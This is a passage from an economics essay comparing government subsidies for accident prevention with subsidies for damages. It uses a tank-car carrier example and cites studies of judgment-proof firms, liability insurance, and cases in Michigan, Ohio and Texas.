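A damage subsidy resembles a payment for failure, so these models help explain why a government that wants to keep firms of doubtful ability might include one among its subsidies. The parallel is incomplete because a failed solar plant mostly hurts its investors, whereas a ruptured tank car hurts other people. The firms' incentives before any subsidy also differ. A carrier that pays for all the harm it causes already has the right incentive to take care, while an innovator who collects only 100 of the 140 that success is worth has too little incentive to pursue it.

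Hou (2021) asks in *Limited liability and investment* why the law protects firms from part of the damage they cause. If a firm also creates benefits that it cannot charge for, making it pay for all of its harm can lead it to invest too little or abandon a worthwhile project. Limiting its liability can then make society better off. As those benefits shrink, full liability approaches the ideal policy. This condition is close to Serpa and Krishnan's, since extra competition is one benefit that firms cannot charge for. A damage subsidy would give firms the same relief without leaving victims undercompensated.

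Bernardo, Talley and Welch (2011), in *A Model of Optimal Government Bailouts*, find a similar condition for rescuing failing firms. A bailout makes managers less afraid of failure, and the taxes that pay for it weaken incentives further, but it can be worthwhile if outsiders benefit greatly from the firm's survival. They recommend that a rescue remove the existing owners and managers, so that expecting a bailout does not make them careless. A government could attach the same condition to a damage subsidy. After an accident, the carrier would keep running, but the people who decided how much care to take would lose their positions. This would be hard to do fairly, since even a careful carrier in the example has an accident one year in five.

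### Paying for care that the government cannot see

Since a government cannot reimburse care that it cannot observe, it might pay only toward safety equipment, Serpa and Krishnan's own example of an ex ante subsidy. This would still sort the carriers, but with more waste. Suppose that half of each carrier's care consists of equipment. Paying 20 percent of the equipment's cost saves the safer carrier 1.25 and the other 0.63, so the safer one still gets about twice as much help. But to keep the safer carrier in business, the government must now pay 37.5 percent of the cost, which leads that carrier to buy far too much equipment. The waste doubles from 0.9 to 1.8, and society's gain falls to 3.2, barely more than the 3 it would get by giving both carriers a lump sum and accepting that the less safe one stays.

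If the ex ante payment were a lump sum unrelated to spending, the government would not have to observe anything. But it could not use the payment to favor safer firms, because both carriers would value the money equally. On this interpretation, a safety subsidy can help the government sort firms only if the payment depends on something that able firms do more of.

Firms can also defeat the sorting by mislabeling their expenses. When the government pays 23.1 percent of care, the less safe carrier is 0.5 short of breaking even. It can make up the difference by reporting about 2.2 of ordinary spending as safety spending, inflating its reported care by roughly a quarter. A carrier buying a new locomotive could easily label that much of the price as safety spending. The government would then be paying to keep a carrier in business that it had meant to let close, and the safer carrier would still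 be spending too much on care.

Cost sharing has an advantage when the government knows very little. Serpa and Krishnan's planner has to judge whether reliability or competition matters more, which requires some idea of what kinds of firm exist. *Subsidizing Research Programs With Severe Information Constraints* (2017) examines research subsidies when the government lacks even that. The policies with the best worst-case result are all matching subsidies, in which the government adds a fixed amount for every dollar the firm spends. They fall short of the ideal outcome if a dollar of public money costs more than a dollar to raise. But research budgets are easier to audit than a carrier's daily vigilance, so this is better evidence for subsidizing the design of safer tank cars than for subsidizing that vigilance.

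### What if firms lie about how safe they can be?

The government cannot find out which carrier is safer just by asking. If it offered 3 to any carrier that called itself the safer one, both would make the claim, and the less safe carrier would collect 3 when it needed only 2. To learn anything useful, the government needs to offer terms that a safer firm would accept and a less safe firm would refuse.

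Endres and colleagues model two polluters that learn from each other's research, and show how liability law can supply such terms. The more efficient firm pays 100,000 for a unit of research and the other pays 200,000. The ideal subsidy is about 1,990 per unit for the efficient firm and about 980 for the other. If the government knows that both kinds of firm exist but not which is which, it has to offer one rate. Strict liability then cannot produce the best outcome, because no single rate gives both firms the right incentive to do research.

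A negligence rule with only a pollution limit also fails. The government could set the limit so that only the efficient firm meets it, but that firm would still need the higher subsidy to do enough research, and at that rate the other firm would do too much. Endres and colleagues solve this with "double negligence", under which a firm escapes liability only if it meets both a pollution limit and a technology standard, each set at the level that is best for the efficient firm. The technology standard makes that firm do enough research, so the government can give every firm the lower subsidy.

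In the paper's numerical example, the efficient firm earns about 466,000 if it complies and 443,000 if it does not, so it complies. The other firm earns about 313,000 if it complies and 369,000 if it does not, so it pays for its pollution instead. Both firms end up with the right amounts of pollution and research, and neither has to tell the government anything about its costs.

This works only if the standard is cheap enough for one firm to meet and too expensive for the other. The obvious alternative is a menu that lets each firm choose between a strict standard with a high subsidy and a looser one with a low subsidy. Endres and colleagues find that a single double negligence rule can do better than such a menu. An efficient firm can meet the looser standard so cheaply that it may choose it, and then the menu does not separate the firms.

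A similar rule would work for the two carriers. Suppose a carrier owes no damages if it lowers its chance of an accident by at least 0.26. The safer carrier can do that for 16.9, which leaves it a profit of 10.1, so it stays. The less safe one earns only 33, so it leaves rather than spend 33.8 to comply or face expected accident costs of 35. The same carrier stays and takes the same amount of care as if the government had paid 23.1 percent of the cost of care, but taxpayers pay nothing. Instead, the people beside the track bear an expected 14 of harm without compensation.

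But a court can apply such a rule only if it can observe care. Endres and colleagues assume that the government sees what firms do and lacks information only about their costs. In Serpa and Krishnan's model, the government sees neither, and a court in such an industry could enforce a standard for equipment but would have trouble enforcing one for vigilance. The firms in Endres and colleagues' model also do not decide whether to stay in business, so the rule does not have to keep any of them from leaving. Their result still shows that subsidies are only one way to sort firms, and that a well-chosen standard may do it more cheaply where regulators can inspect what matters.

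### Limiting the number of firms

A government that worries about attracting dangerous firms could instead issue a limited number of licenses, which is useful when a subsidy would attract many new firms. In the earlier pollution example, a subsidy made ten carriers safer but attracted so many more that total accidents rose slightly. If the government had allowed only ten carriers, accidents would have fallen from 4 a year to 2.

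If the government limits the number of firms, it still needs a way to choose them. Suppose it offers one license and a lump sum of 3, and picks at random between the two carriers. Society gains 5 if it picks the safer carrier and loses 2 if it picks the less safe one, so the average gain is 1.5. Subsidizing care gives 4.1 because the firms' own decisions determine which of them operate. An auction would not reliably do better than a random pick, since the license would go to the carrier that expected the most profit, which in this example is the less safe one.

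If the government could identify the safer carrier, for instance from a long accident record or a thorough inspection, it could give the lump sum to that carrier alone and gain the full 5. It should be willing to spend up to 0.9 a year to find out, because it would otherwise lose that amount by making the safer carrier spend too much on care. Allowing only one carrier would still be a mistake if competition were worth 6, because society would gain 9 with both and at most 5 with one.

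## What changes when a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes?

A firm that can lose only part of what an accident costs takes too little care, and this reverses the comparison between the two subsidies. Subsidizing part of the cost of care can restore the right level of care. Subsidizing the damages that the firm could not have paid compensates victims but has no effect on safety, and subsidizing more than that reduces safety. A government can also make an insurer, a lender or a business partner liable for the harm the firm causes, but this reliably improves care only if that party can see how careful the firm is.

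### Half the assets, half the care

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court awards. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who may cause $100,000 of harm. A court can take only the $30,000, so the person treats the accident as if it did $30,000 of harm. They may therefore take too little care, and may also take up activities they should avoid. An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on safety.

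Suppose the chemical carrier from the earlier example has assets of *A* = 50, while an accident still does harm of *D* = 100. As before, *k* = 500 and all sums are in millions of dollars a year. The carrier now minimizes

(*k*/2)*e*² + (0.4 − *e*)*A*,

which gives *e* = *A*/*k* = 0.1, half the right level of 0.2. Its spending on care falls from 10 to 2.5 and the chance of an accident rises from 20 to 30 percent. The total cost of care and expected harm rises from 30 to 32.5. Victims receive 50 after an accident that cost them 100, so on average they go short by 15 a year. The example assumes that the owners take out each year's earnings before a court can reach them.

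The carrier's own accident costs fall from 30 to 17.5. It earns 27 before those costs, so it makes 9.5 and stays. If it had to pay for all the harm it caused, it would lose 3 and leave. It doesn't need a subsidy to stay, because its victims in effect already provide one by bearing the harm it can't pay for. The purpose of a subsidy is now to make the carrier safer.

If a court can observe care, a negligence rule could do this without any public money. Suppose the carrier owes nothing as long as its level of care is at least 0.2. It can spend 10 and escape liability, or take less care and face costs of 17.5, so it complies. Any carrier with assets above about 27 would do the same. Shavell explains that negligence gives a sharper incentive because meeting the standard removes liability altogether, while under strict liability more care only makes liability less likely. But the victims of a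 careful carrier receive nothing, as in the earlier negligence example.

### Paying for care

Under strict liability, a government that pays a fraction *s* of the cost of care changes what the carrier minimizes to

(1 − *s*)(*k*/2)*e*² + (0.4 − *e*)*A*.

The carrier then chooses *e* = *A* / ((1 − *s*)*k*). This equals the right level, *D*/*k*, when 1 − *s* = *A*/*D*, so the government should pay

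*s* = 1 − *A*/*D*.

A carrier that can pay for only half the harm from an accident gains only half the benefit of preventing it, so a subsidy for half the cost of prevention restores its incentive to take care. In general, the subsidy's share of the cost should equal the share of the harm that the carrier cannot pay. This rule holds for any smooth cost of care. If the harm is 100, a carrier with assets of 80 needs a subsidy of 20 percent, and one with assets of 10 needs 90 percent. At 90 percent, the carrier has little reason to keep its safety spending low or to report it honestly.

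The subsidy costs taxpayers 5 a year. It lowers the carrier's own accident costs by 2.5, to 15, and the harm that victims bear without compensation by 5, to 10. The total accident cost, including the subsidy, therefore falls by 2.5. But if raising a dollar in taxes costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the government should limit the subsidy to about 40 percent and accept a care level of about 0.165.

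If care is half equipment and half vigilance, and the government can observe only the equipment, a 50 percent subsidy raises equipment to its proper level but leaves vigilance at half its proper level. Half of the original waste of 2.5 remains.

The subsidy also makes the business more attractive, although too many firms may already be in it. Before the subsidy, a carrier had to earn at least 17.5 to stay in business. Now 15 is enough, while its accidents and care still cost society 30. A safety subsidy therefore corrects one of the two mistakes Shavell describes and makes the other somewhat worse.

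Owners can also choose how much a firm has to lose. Hou recalls a New York case in which one man owned ten taxi companies with two cabs each. When a cab hit a pedestrian, the victim could collect only from that company and its $10,000 of insurance. If the carrier's owners moved 25 of its 50 in assets to another company, its accident costs would fall from 17.5 to 9.4 without a subsidy, and from 15 to 7.5 with one that followed the 1 − *A*/*D* rule. The subsidy makes the move slightly less profitable, but after the move taxpayers would pay 75 percent of the cost of care, or 7.5 a year.

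### Paying for damages

If the government pays the 50 that the carrier cannot, victims receive everything they are owed. The carrier still loses 50 in an accident, so its care stays at 0.1. Taxpayers spend 15 a year on average, three times what the safety subsidy costs, and the spending prevents no accidents. The payment also would not help a carrier that was about to leave, because all the money goes to victims.

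The same is true of any subsidy that covers up to half the damages. If the government pays 30 percent, the carrier owes 70 and still loses all of its 50 in assets. The subsidy lowers care only when it covers more than 1 − *A*/*D* of the damages. If the government pays 60 percent, the carrier owes 40, care falls to 0.08 and the chance of an accident rises to 32 percent.

Paying equal shares of the carrier's care and damages left its care unchanged when it could pay for all the harm, but raises its care when it cannot. If the government pays 10 percent of both, the carrier owes 90 and still loses 50, so only the help with care affects what it does. Its care rises to 0.11, which is a small improvement.

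A damage subsidy leaves a firm's incentive to take care intact only if it starts where the firm's own money runs out. The US launch program instead starts above a fixed amount of insurance. For a company with few assets beyond its insurance, the two starting points are nearly the same, but for a company with large assets, the program covers claims the company could have paid itself.

### When care uses up the firm's money

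The analysis so far assumes that spending on care does not reduce what victims can collect. *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (Beard 1990) considers a firm that pays for care out of the assets victims could claim. If an accident bankrupts the firm, it would have lost that money to victims anyway, so it bears the cost of care only in years without an accident. The prospect of bankruptcy lowers both the cost and the benefit of care to the firm, so the firm may take too little care or too much.

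A firm with more assets does not always take more care. With assets of 50, the carrier's level of care would be 0.127 rather than 0.1, and a subsidy of 44 percent would be enough to correct it. With 90, its care would happen to be exactly right, at 0.2. With 100, it would take slightly too much care, 0.216, because an accident would still bankrupt it after it had paid for care. With 120, it could pay for both care and damages, and its care would return to 0.2.

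The discount on care equals the chance of an accident, which is about 27 percent for the carrier with assets of 50. If the chance were one in a thousand, care would be only 0.1 percent cheaper, so the 1 − *A*/*D* rule is almost exact for rare accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that the effect matters less as accidents become less likely.

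### Paying for years without an accident

A government that cannot observe care can still make an accident more expensive for the carrier. Suppose it pays the carrier 50 after every year without an accident, and lets victims take all of the carrier's assets after an accident. An accident then costs the carrier 100, with 50 in assets and 50 in the missed reward, so it chooses care of 0.2. In general the reward has to be *D* − *A*. If a dollar of profit counts the same as a dollar of public revenue, this policy achieves the best possible level of care.

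The difficulty is that the carrier earns the reward in 80 percent of years, at an average cost of 40.

| The government pays | Care, *e* | Chance of accident | Total accident cost | Public money | Harm victims are not paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 30% | 32.5 | 0 | 15 |
| 50% of care | 0.2 | 20% | 30 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% of damages | 0.1 | 30% | 32.5 | 15 | 0 |
| 60% of damages | 0.08 | 32% | 33.6 | 19.2 | 0 |
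| 50 for each year without an accident | 0.2 | 20% | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Spending 40 to save 2.5 makes sense only if public money costs almost nothing to raise. If raising each dollar costs an extra 5 cents, the best reward falls to about 30 and care falls to 0.16. Above about 14 cents, no reward is worth paying.

Hiriart and Martimort (2005), in *The Benefits of Extended Liability*, derive the general condition for a firm with no cash at all. In their notation, *e* is the probability that no accident happens and *ψ*(*e*) is what the firm's care costs it. If public money were free to raise, the best care would satisfy *D* = *ψ*′(*e*), meaning that a little more care costs exactly as much as the harm it prevents. If each public dollar costs an extra *λ*, the condition becomes

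*D* = *ψ*′(*e*) + (*λ*/(1 + *λ*)) × *eψ*″(*e*).

The added term reflects the extra profit the firm must receive before it will take more care. A firm without cash has nothing to lose, so only a larger reward can motivate it, and the government pays that reward whenever no accident happens. The government therefore settles for less care than would otherwise be ideal.

The cost of public money also determines whether the government should subsidize specific investments, such as stronger tank cars, on top of the reward. If profits and public revenue count equally, it never should, because the reward already makes the firm face the whole harm and a subsidy would lead it to buy too many tank cars. If public revenue counts for more, the best policy generally includes such a subsidy, probably because the government keeps the reward low to save money, and the firm then invests too little in making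 accidents easier to prevent. In the example, where each dollar of public money costs an extra 30 cents, the government does best by offering no reward and paying about 40 percent of the cost of care.

Sproul and Zilberman reach nearly the same policy through different reasoning. They recommend a fixed payment in advance, which can also solve the judgment-proof problem if it is large enough for the firm to pay any damages it owes. The carrier would receive 50 at the start of the year, keep it in the business and be liable for 100. When care affects the chance of an accident, the firm has to receive the payment every year, including years without an accident, so the policy is most expensive relative to the harm where accidents are rare.

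It becomes even more expensive when the government cannot tell firms apart, because every firm must receive as much as the one that needs the most. Suppose one carrier in ten hauls a chemical that could cause harm of 300, and all ten have assets of 50. Each would have to receive 250, although nine need only 50.

Under the proposed alternative, the compulsory insurance pool, each firm receives the industry's average expected damages at the start of the year and pays the full cost of any harm it causes into the pool after an accident. If the safer and less safe carriers from the previous section could pay for all the harm they caused, their expected damages would be 20 and 30, so each would receive 25. On average, the safer carrier would gain 5 a year and the less safe one would lose 5.

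In the example, the pool only partly solves the judgment-proof problem. If both carriers have assets of 50, neither can pay 100 into the pool, and the pool balances when each receives about 21 and therefore has about 71 to lose. The safer carrier's care rises from 0.1 to 0.14. But victims lose the 50 they used to receive, because that money now goes back to the carriers. Sproul and Zilberman also acknowledge that both the subsidy and the pool can attract firms that should not operate, unless the government can identify them and keep them out.

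### Requiring insurance or assets

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of his premium would pay for harm he would never have had to pay for himself. A government can require such firms to buy insurance.

If insurers can observe how much care a carrier takes and set premiums accordingly, compulsory insurance works very well. A fully insured carrier pays a premium of 100 times its chance of an accident, so it chooses a care level of 0.2 and spends 30 on care and insurance together. Its victims receive full compensation. But the carrier earns only 27 before these costs, so the original problem returns and the carrier leaves the market. A lump-sum subsidy of 3 would keep it in business. Compulsory insurance with this subsidy is therefore cheaper than paying 5 toward care, and much better for victims.

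If insurers cannot observe care, a fully insured carrier has no financial reason to take any. The usual legal requirement is less extreme, because a firm's own assets count toward it. Suppose the carrier's cover and the assets it has left after paying the premium must total 100. It would buy cover of 77.5 for a premium of 27.5, leaving only 22.5 of its own to lose. Its care would fall to 0.045, less than half its level without insurance. Shavell points out this less familiar kind of moral hazard, in which the premium reduces what the firm has at stake. The carrier in the example would leave, since its accident costs would be 36, but a carrier that earned 40 would stay and be more dangerous than before.

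A minimum asset requirement avoids that danger because it does not weaken the incentives of the firms it lets in, but it excludes some firms that ought to operate. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, but where accidents are so unlikely that the expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million in assets would keep out owners who could easily cover the expected harm.

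The best minimum asset requirement is lower than the harm a firm could cause, because a firm whose assets fall just short of the harm has almost the right incentives. Letting in a few such firms that should stay out does very little damage, while turning away the good ones loses everything they would have contributed. Shavell compares asset requirements with compulsory insurance using an activity that has a 10 percent chance of doing harm of 100, however careful people are. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and one-third would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. A minimum of 50 in assets keeps out everyone who would gain only 5, but it also keeps out people who would gain 15 and have assets between 10 and 50. Compulsory insurance lets them in for a premium of 10, and it cannot make anyone less careful because care doesn't affect the risk in this example.

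Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance are easier to justify for companies than for individuals. If companies can borrow against future earnings to pay a premium, compulsory insurance need not exclude a business worth running. They can also raise more capital, so a higher asset minimum keeps out fewer good firms. The case for exclusion is stronger when care reduces the size of an accident rather than its likelihood. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) finds that banning judgment-proof parties completely can be best in that case.

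### Making lenders and partners liable

A law can also let victims collect from a richer party that does business with the firm. The 1980 US hazardous waste cleanup law allows this in some circumstances. In 1986, a court held a bank liable for cleanup costs because it was in effect the owner of the polluted site. This risk of liability gives a lender a reason to insist on care before it lends, if it can see how its borrower operates.

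A lender that cannot see this will charge more. It collects the extra charge only in years without an accident, when the borrower is solvent. Suppose the carrier's lender has to pay the 50 that the carrier cannot. It would need to add 27.5 to the carrier's repayments in each accident-free year to break even. The carrier then keeps less of its reward for avoiding accidents, and its care falls to 0.045, the same level as under insurance that ignored care. Hiriart and Martimort also cite research in which lender liability deters worthwhile projects or changes which firms apply for loans.

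In their own model, the firm has a partner, such as a chemical company that hires a small firm to dispose of its waste, and the contract between them can undo the government's incentives. To keep as much of the profit as it can, a partner with strong bargaining power offers terms under which the firm earns less from being careful. If the government can regulate the contract, it can forbid such terms, and making the partner liable adds nothing. But environmental regulators usually lack the legal right or the expertise to examine private contracts. In that case, the threat of a large fine gives the partner a reason to offer better terms. If the partner is rich enough, the result is as good as if the government had regulated the contract.

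Extended liability does little when the firm has most of the bargaining power, because its partner then has little influence over what the firm earns from taking care. Which of the two is legally liable matters less than how much money a court can collect from both together, because they can shift the cost between them in their contract.

Lenders and insurers can both learn more about a firm by paying to monitor it. Feess and Hege, in *Environmental Harm and Financial Responsibility*, find that ordinary strict liability and lender liability both distort how firms finance themselves and lead them to take too little care. They favor requiring firms to have full cover and letting them choose whether an insurer or a lender provides it, which can produce the best outcome under some conditions.

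### When it helps that the firm cannot pay

The carrier's inability to pay for all the harm it causes keeps it in business, though all of these remedies treat that inability as a defect. Buyers gain 8 beyond what they pay, so society still gains 2.5 from the carrier (27 + 8 − 32.5) even when its care is only 0.1. If the law made the carrier pay for all the harm and offered no subsidy, it would leave the market and society would gain nothing.

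This effect underlies Hou's defense of limited liability, the rule that a company's investors can lose no more than they put in. The rule works as a hidden subsidy that victims pay for. Requiring insurance for the full harm would remove that subsidy and could leave society worse off, although requiring partial coverage might help.

The hidden subsidy is seldom the right size. In the example, limiting the carrier's liability to 86 would have been enough to keep it operating, with the same effect on care as the earlier 14 percent damage subsidy. With only 50 to lose, the carrier receives far more help than it needs and takes much less care. Hou finds that limited liability can also lead firms to operate on too large a scale, especially where competition is strong. A firm with limited liability has more reason to be safe if it owns its equipment instead of leasing it, because victims can then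 seize the equipment.

Limited liability also applies to every firm, regardless of how much its buyers gain. If buyers gained only 1 beyond what they paid, the carrier would still make 9.5 a year and stay in business, and society would lose 4.5.

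## What happened where governments paid for safety or for damages?

When Michigan stopped paying to clean up leaks from fuel tanks and made the tanks' owners buy private insurance, leaks fell faster there than in neighboring states. In Ohio, injuries fell sharply at workplaces that received grants for safety equipment, although the study had no control group. After Texas reduced the protection that bankruptcy gave oil and gas producers, many of the smallest ones left. The United States has limited the liability of nuclear plants since 1957, but nobody has measured whether the limit makes them less safe. These cases mostly fit the theory, but none compares a safety subsidy with a damage subsidy in the same industry.

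### Michigan stops paying for fuel leaks

Underground steel fuel tanks rust and leak, and the fuel can contaminate drinking water. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required tank owners, most of them gas stations, to show that they could pay for leaks, with at least $1 million of coverage per leak from either an insurer or a state program. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than a station will ever earn, so without this coverage many owners would have been judgment-proof.

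The stations protested that private insurance was expensive or unavailable and that many of them would close. Many states responded by setting up funds that paid for cleanup and for harm to neighbors. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, and a tax of about 1 cent per gallon of fuel covered the rest. The funds subsidized nearly 100 percent of damages, and owners paid the same fee for a new fiberglass tank as for a rusting steel one.

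The funds were supposed to help only owners who met federal technical standards, but states did not enforce this condition well. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said this was because owners and legislators had come to see the payments as an entitlement, and because refusing to pay would have left the ground polluted. Any government that attaches safety conditions to a damage subsidy may also find it hard to withhold payment, because by the time it discovers a violation there are victims who need the money.

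Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied what happened when Michigan gave up its fund. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, and Indiana's fund had enough money to continue. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 its tank owners had to buy private insurance.

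Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004, one large insurer's annual premiums ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years. Replacing three 25-year-old tanks a year early cost about $2,700 in financing and saved $3,300 in premiums. Owners covered by a state fund had no such incentive to buy safer tanks or replace old ones early.

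The table gives the average number of leaks per year for every 100 sites, counting sites that had closed.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 | 61 |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 | 46 |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 49 |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were forcing owners to close or upgrade old tanks. But Michigan's leak rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks and $400 million less in cleanup costs.

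The end of the subsidy did not cause the extra closures that stations had feared. Between 1990 and 2003, the share of sites in operation fell from 90 to 34 percent in Michigan and from 88 to 31 percent in Illinois. Yin and colleagues point out that insurance cost a typical station only $1,000 to $3,000 a year, too little to close a sound business. By then private insurance was also easier to buy than it had been in the 1980s. The case for the funds may have been reasonable when the states created them but out of date a few years later.

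About half of Michigan's extra improvement came from sites that operated throughout the period. Their owners removed 16 percent of their tanks, while owners of similar sites in Illinois removed almost none. The other half came from sites that closed, which in Michigan had leaked more often than the sites that closed elsewhere. This fits the earlier model, in which a damage subsidy is worth most to the least safe firms, so ending it should drive them out first. The evidence for this half is weaker, though, because the Michigan sites that would later close were already leaking 1.7 times as often as their counterparts in Illinois before 1995, and the ratio hardly changed afterward.

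Other things could explain part of the result. Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. The paper's margins of error account only for mistakes in the records, not for anything else that may have changed in Michigan in 1995. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down. That seems unlikely to explain much, because the fine for not reporting a leak is $11,000 a day and inspectors test the soil when a tank is removed.

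Michigan also changed two things at once. It stopped subsidizing damages, and insurers began to charge owners according to their risk. A state fund that charged more for old steel tanks might have prevented many of the same leaks, but Yin and colleagues knew of no fund that even took a station's past leaks into account. As a middle course, Washington State sells cheap reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to private companies that cover tanks and requires them to pass the discount on to owners. Owners there receive a subsidy but still pay more for a riskier tank. Yin and colleagues left open whether this works as well as Michigan's system.

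### Ohio pays for safety equipment

The best-known US program that pays for prevention protects employees rather than outsiders. The Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation insures about two-thirds of the state's workers against injury on the job. Since 1999 it has given employers grants for equipment such as lifting tables, machine guards and slip-resistant floors. In the program's first decade, the grants paid 67 to 80 percent of the cost, up to $40,000.

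Under the earlier rule for judgment-proof firms, a subsidy that large is the right size for an employer that bears only a fifth to a third of the cost of an injury. Ohio's employers are insured, so they do not pay the full cost directly. A small employer's premium reflects only part of its own record, and about 46 percent of the bureau's customers belong to group plans or other programs that discount their ratings. These employers had too little reason to buy safety equipment on their own, but nobody has worked out whether the grants were the right size.

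*The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2014) examined all 468 employers that received grants from 2003 to 2009 and completed their reports. It compared injury claims from the two years before the new equipment arrived with claims from the two years after, counting only claims by workers who would use it. Claims were already falling by 11 percent a year. On top of that trend, claims per worker fell by 66 percent, with a margin of error from 42 to 81 percent. Claims involving lost work time fell by 78 percent, and the cost of claims per worker fell by 81 percent.

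There was no control group, and employers chose whether to apply. Bureau staff thought that applicants cared more about safety than most employers did. For most of the period, applicants also needed to have had at least one recent injury that the equipment could have prevented. Because injuries are partly a matter of luck, an employer that qualifies after an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without the equipment, an effect known as regression to the mean.

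Wurzelbacher and colleagues checked whether claims had fallen only because they were returning to normal after a sudden jump, and found few signs of this. Claims were about the same in each of the two years before the equipment arrived, so employers do not seem to have applied after a jump. Claims also kept falling during the second year afterward, whereas a simple return to normal would have happened at once. Workers at the same firms who did not use the equipment had no significant change in claims. They are the study's closest equivalent to a control group, although they did different jobs.

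Even so, 66 percent is probably too high an estimate of the equipment's own effect. The study counted every injury to these workers, even those the equipment could not have prevented. Each grant also came with a visit from a safety consultant, who inspected the whole site and reviewed five years of claims. Employers then had to report their injuries every quarter. Wurzelbacher and colleagues suggest that this attention made employers more careful in general. If so, the state might have achieved part of the improvement with inspections alone. Employers also reported the figures themselves and had some reason to make the program look successful.

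The grants could still be a good investment even if they caused only a small part of the measured improvement. In the largest group, from 2005, claims cost $226 a year per full-time worker before the equipment arrived and $40 after. Those figures count only what the insurer paid within about 30 months, and the final cost of claims is roughly three times as high. The average employer had 49 affected workers, so it would eventually save about $27,000 a year. A $40,000 grant would pay for itself in a year and a half if it caused the whole improvement, and in six years if it caused a quarter of it. This calculation leaves out the employer's own contribution and the workers' pain. It also assumes that employers would not have bought the equipment without a grant, which the study did not test.

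Workers' claims did not fall at the eight employers that bought ventilation equipment. Diseases caused by bad air take years to develop, so a study that followed employers for two years after the purchase could not have detected the benefit. A grant program judged by its claims record will tend to favor equipment that prevents common injuries over equipment that prevents rare or slow-developing ones. The claims record did influence spending in Ohio, where the bureau quadrupled the program's annual budget partly because of the study, according to Robins, Naber and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Intervention Grant Programs Can Be Effective in Preventing Workplace Injuries*.

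### Texas makes oil producers post bonds

Texas tested the effect of withdrawing the hidden subsidy that judgment-proof firms receive. When an oil or gas well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it to keep it from polluting land and water. An operator with few assets could instead go out of business and leave the state with an orphan well, a well with no solvent owner.

A state can prevent this by requiring a bond, which is a guarantee that an insurer or similar company will pay if the operator does not. Texas required bonds, but operators could avoid them through alternatives that included paying a fee of 3 percent of the bond's value or pledging personal property, according to a committee document from the Texas Legislature. A law passed in 2001 raised the fee to 12.5 percent, ended the personal property option and set the remaining cheap alternatives to expire in 2004. Insurers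 base the price of cover on an operator's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) measured the law's effects by comparing operators that already needed a bond with similar ones that did not need one yet. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. Operators could not put off the date because the state had assigned the renewal months.

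The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, gives the percentage of operators that left the industry in each year, counted from March to February.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (law takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5 | 28.3 | 8.4 |
| Second fifth | 9.9 | 22.1 | 6.6 |
| Middle fifth | 8.2 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4 | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| Largest fifth | 7.0 | 7.1 | 4.3 |

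Operators in the smallest fifth had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue, so a court could take almost nothing from them. Operators in the largest fifth, most of which had over $1 million in annual revenue, left at the same rate as the year before. The American Economic Association reports that the operators that left were the small ones with the worst environmental records.

Larger firms with better records took over most of the oil production that small firms gave up. In the year the law took effect, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smaller three-fifths of operators changed hands, compared with 9 percent in a normal year. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks that this production may have cost society more than it was worth. Producing at a loss to society is the mistake that the earlier example of the judgment-proof carrier would lead us to expect.

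The environment also improved. Operators leaving the industry abandoned about eight wells for every 100 leases before the law and two or three after it. Violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51 percent when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison.

The blowout result is the weakest of these. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so the figures cover the whole state and do not show whether small firms caused the improvement. He also counts from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone needed a bond. Some operators may have begun behaving better early because an insurer would soon examine their records. The evidence on which firms left is much stronger, because the jump in exits coincides with the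 deadline and is concentrated among small firms.

Owners can also protect their assets by dividing a business into several companies, as the New York taxi owner did. In Texas, 1,175 of the 10,489 operators had ownership ties to at least one other operator. Boomhower repeated the main comparisons, counting each group of linked operators as one firm, and the results hardly changed.

Some of the operators that left may have been worth keeping. According to the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to loosen the rules argued that many small producers could not find a bond at a reasonable price, and that the insurance market had changed after September 11, 2001. If insurers were refusing good operators along with bad ones, the law closed some businesses for reasons unrelated to safety. A subsidy toward the price of a bond could have kept them open, provided that riskier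 operators still paid more.

The law did not end the problem either. Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, up 37 percent from a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

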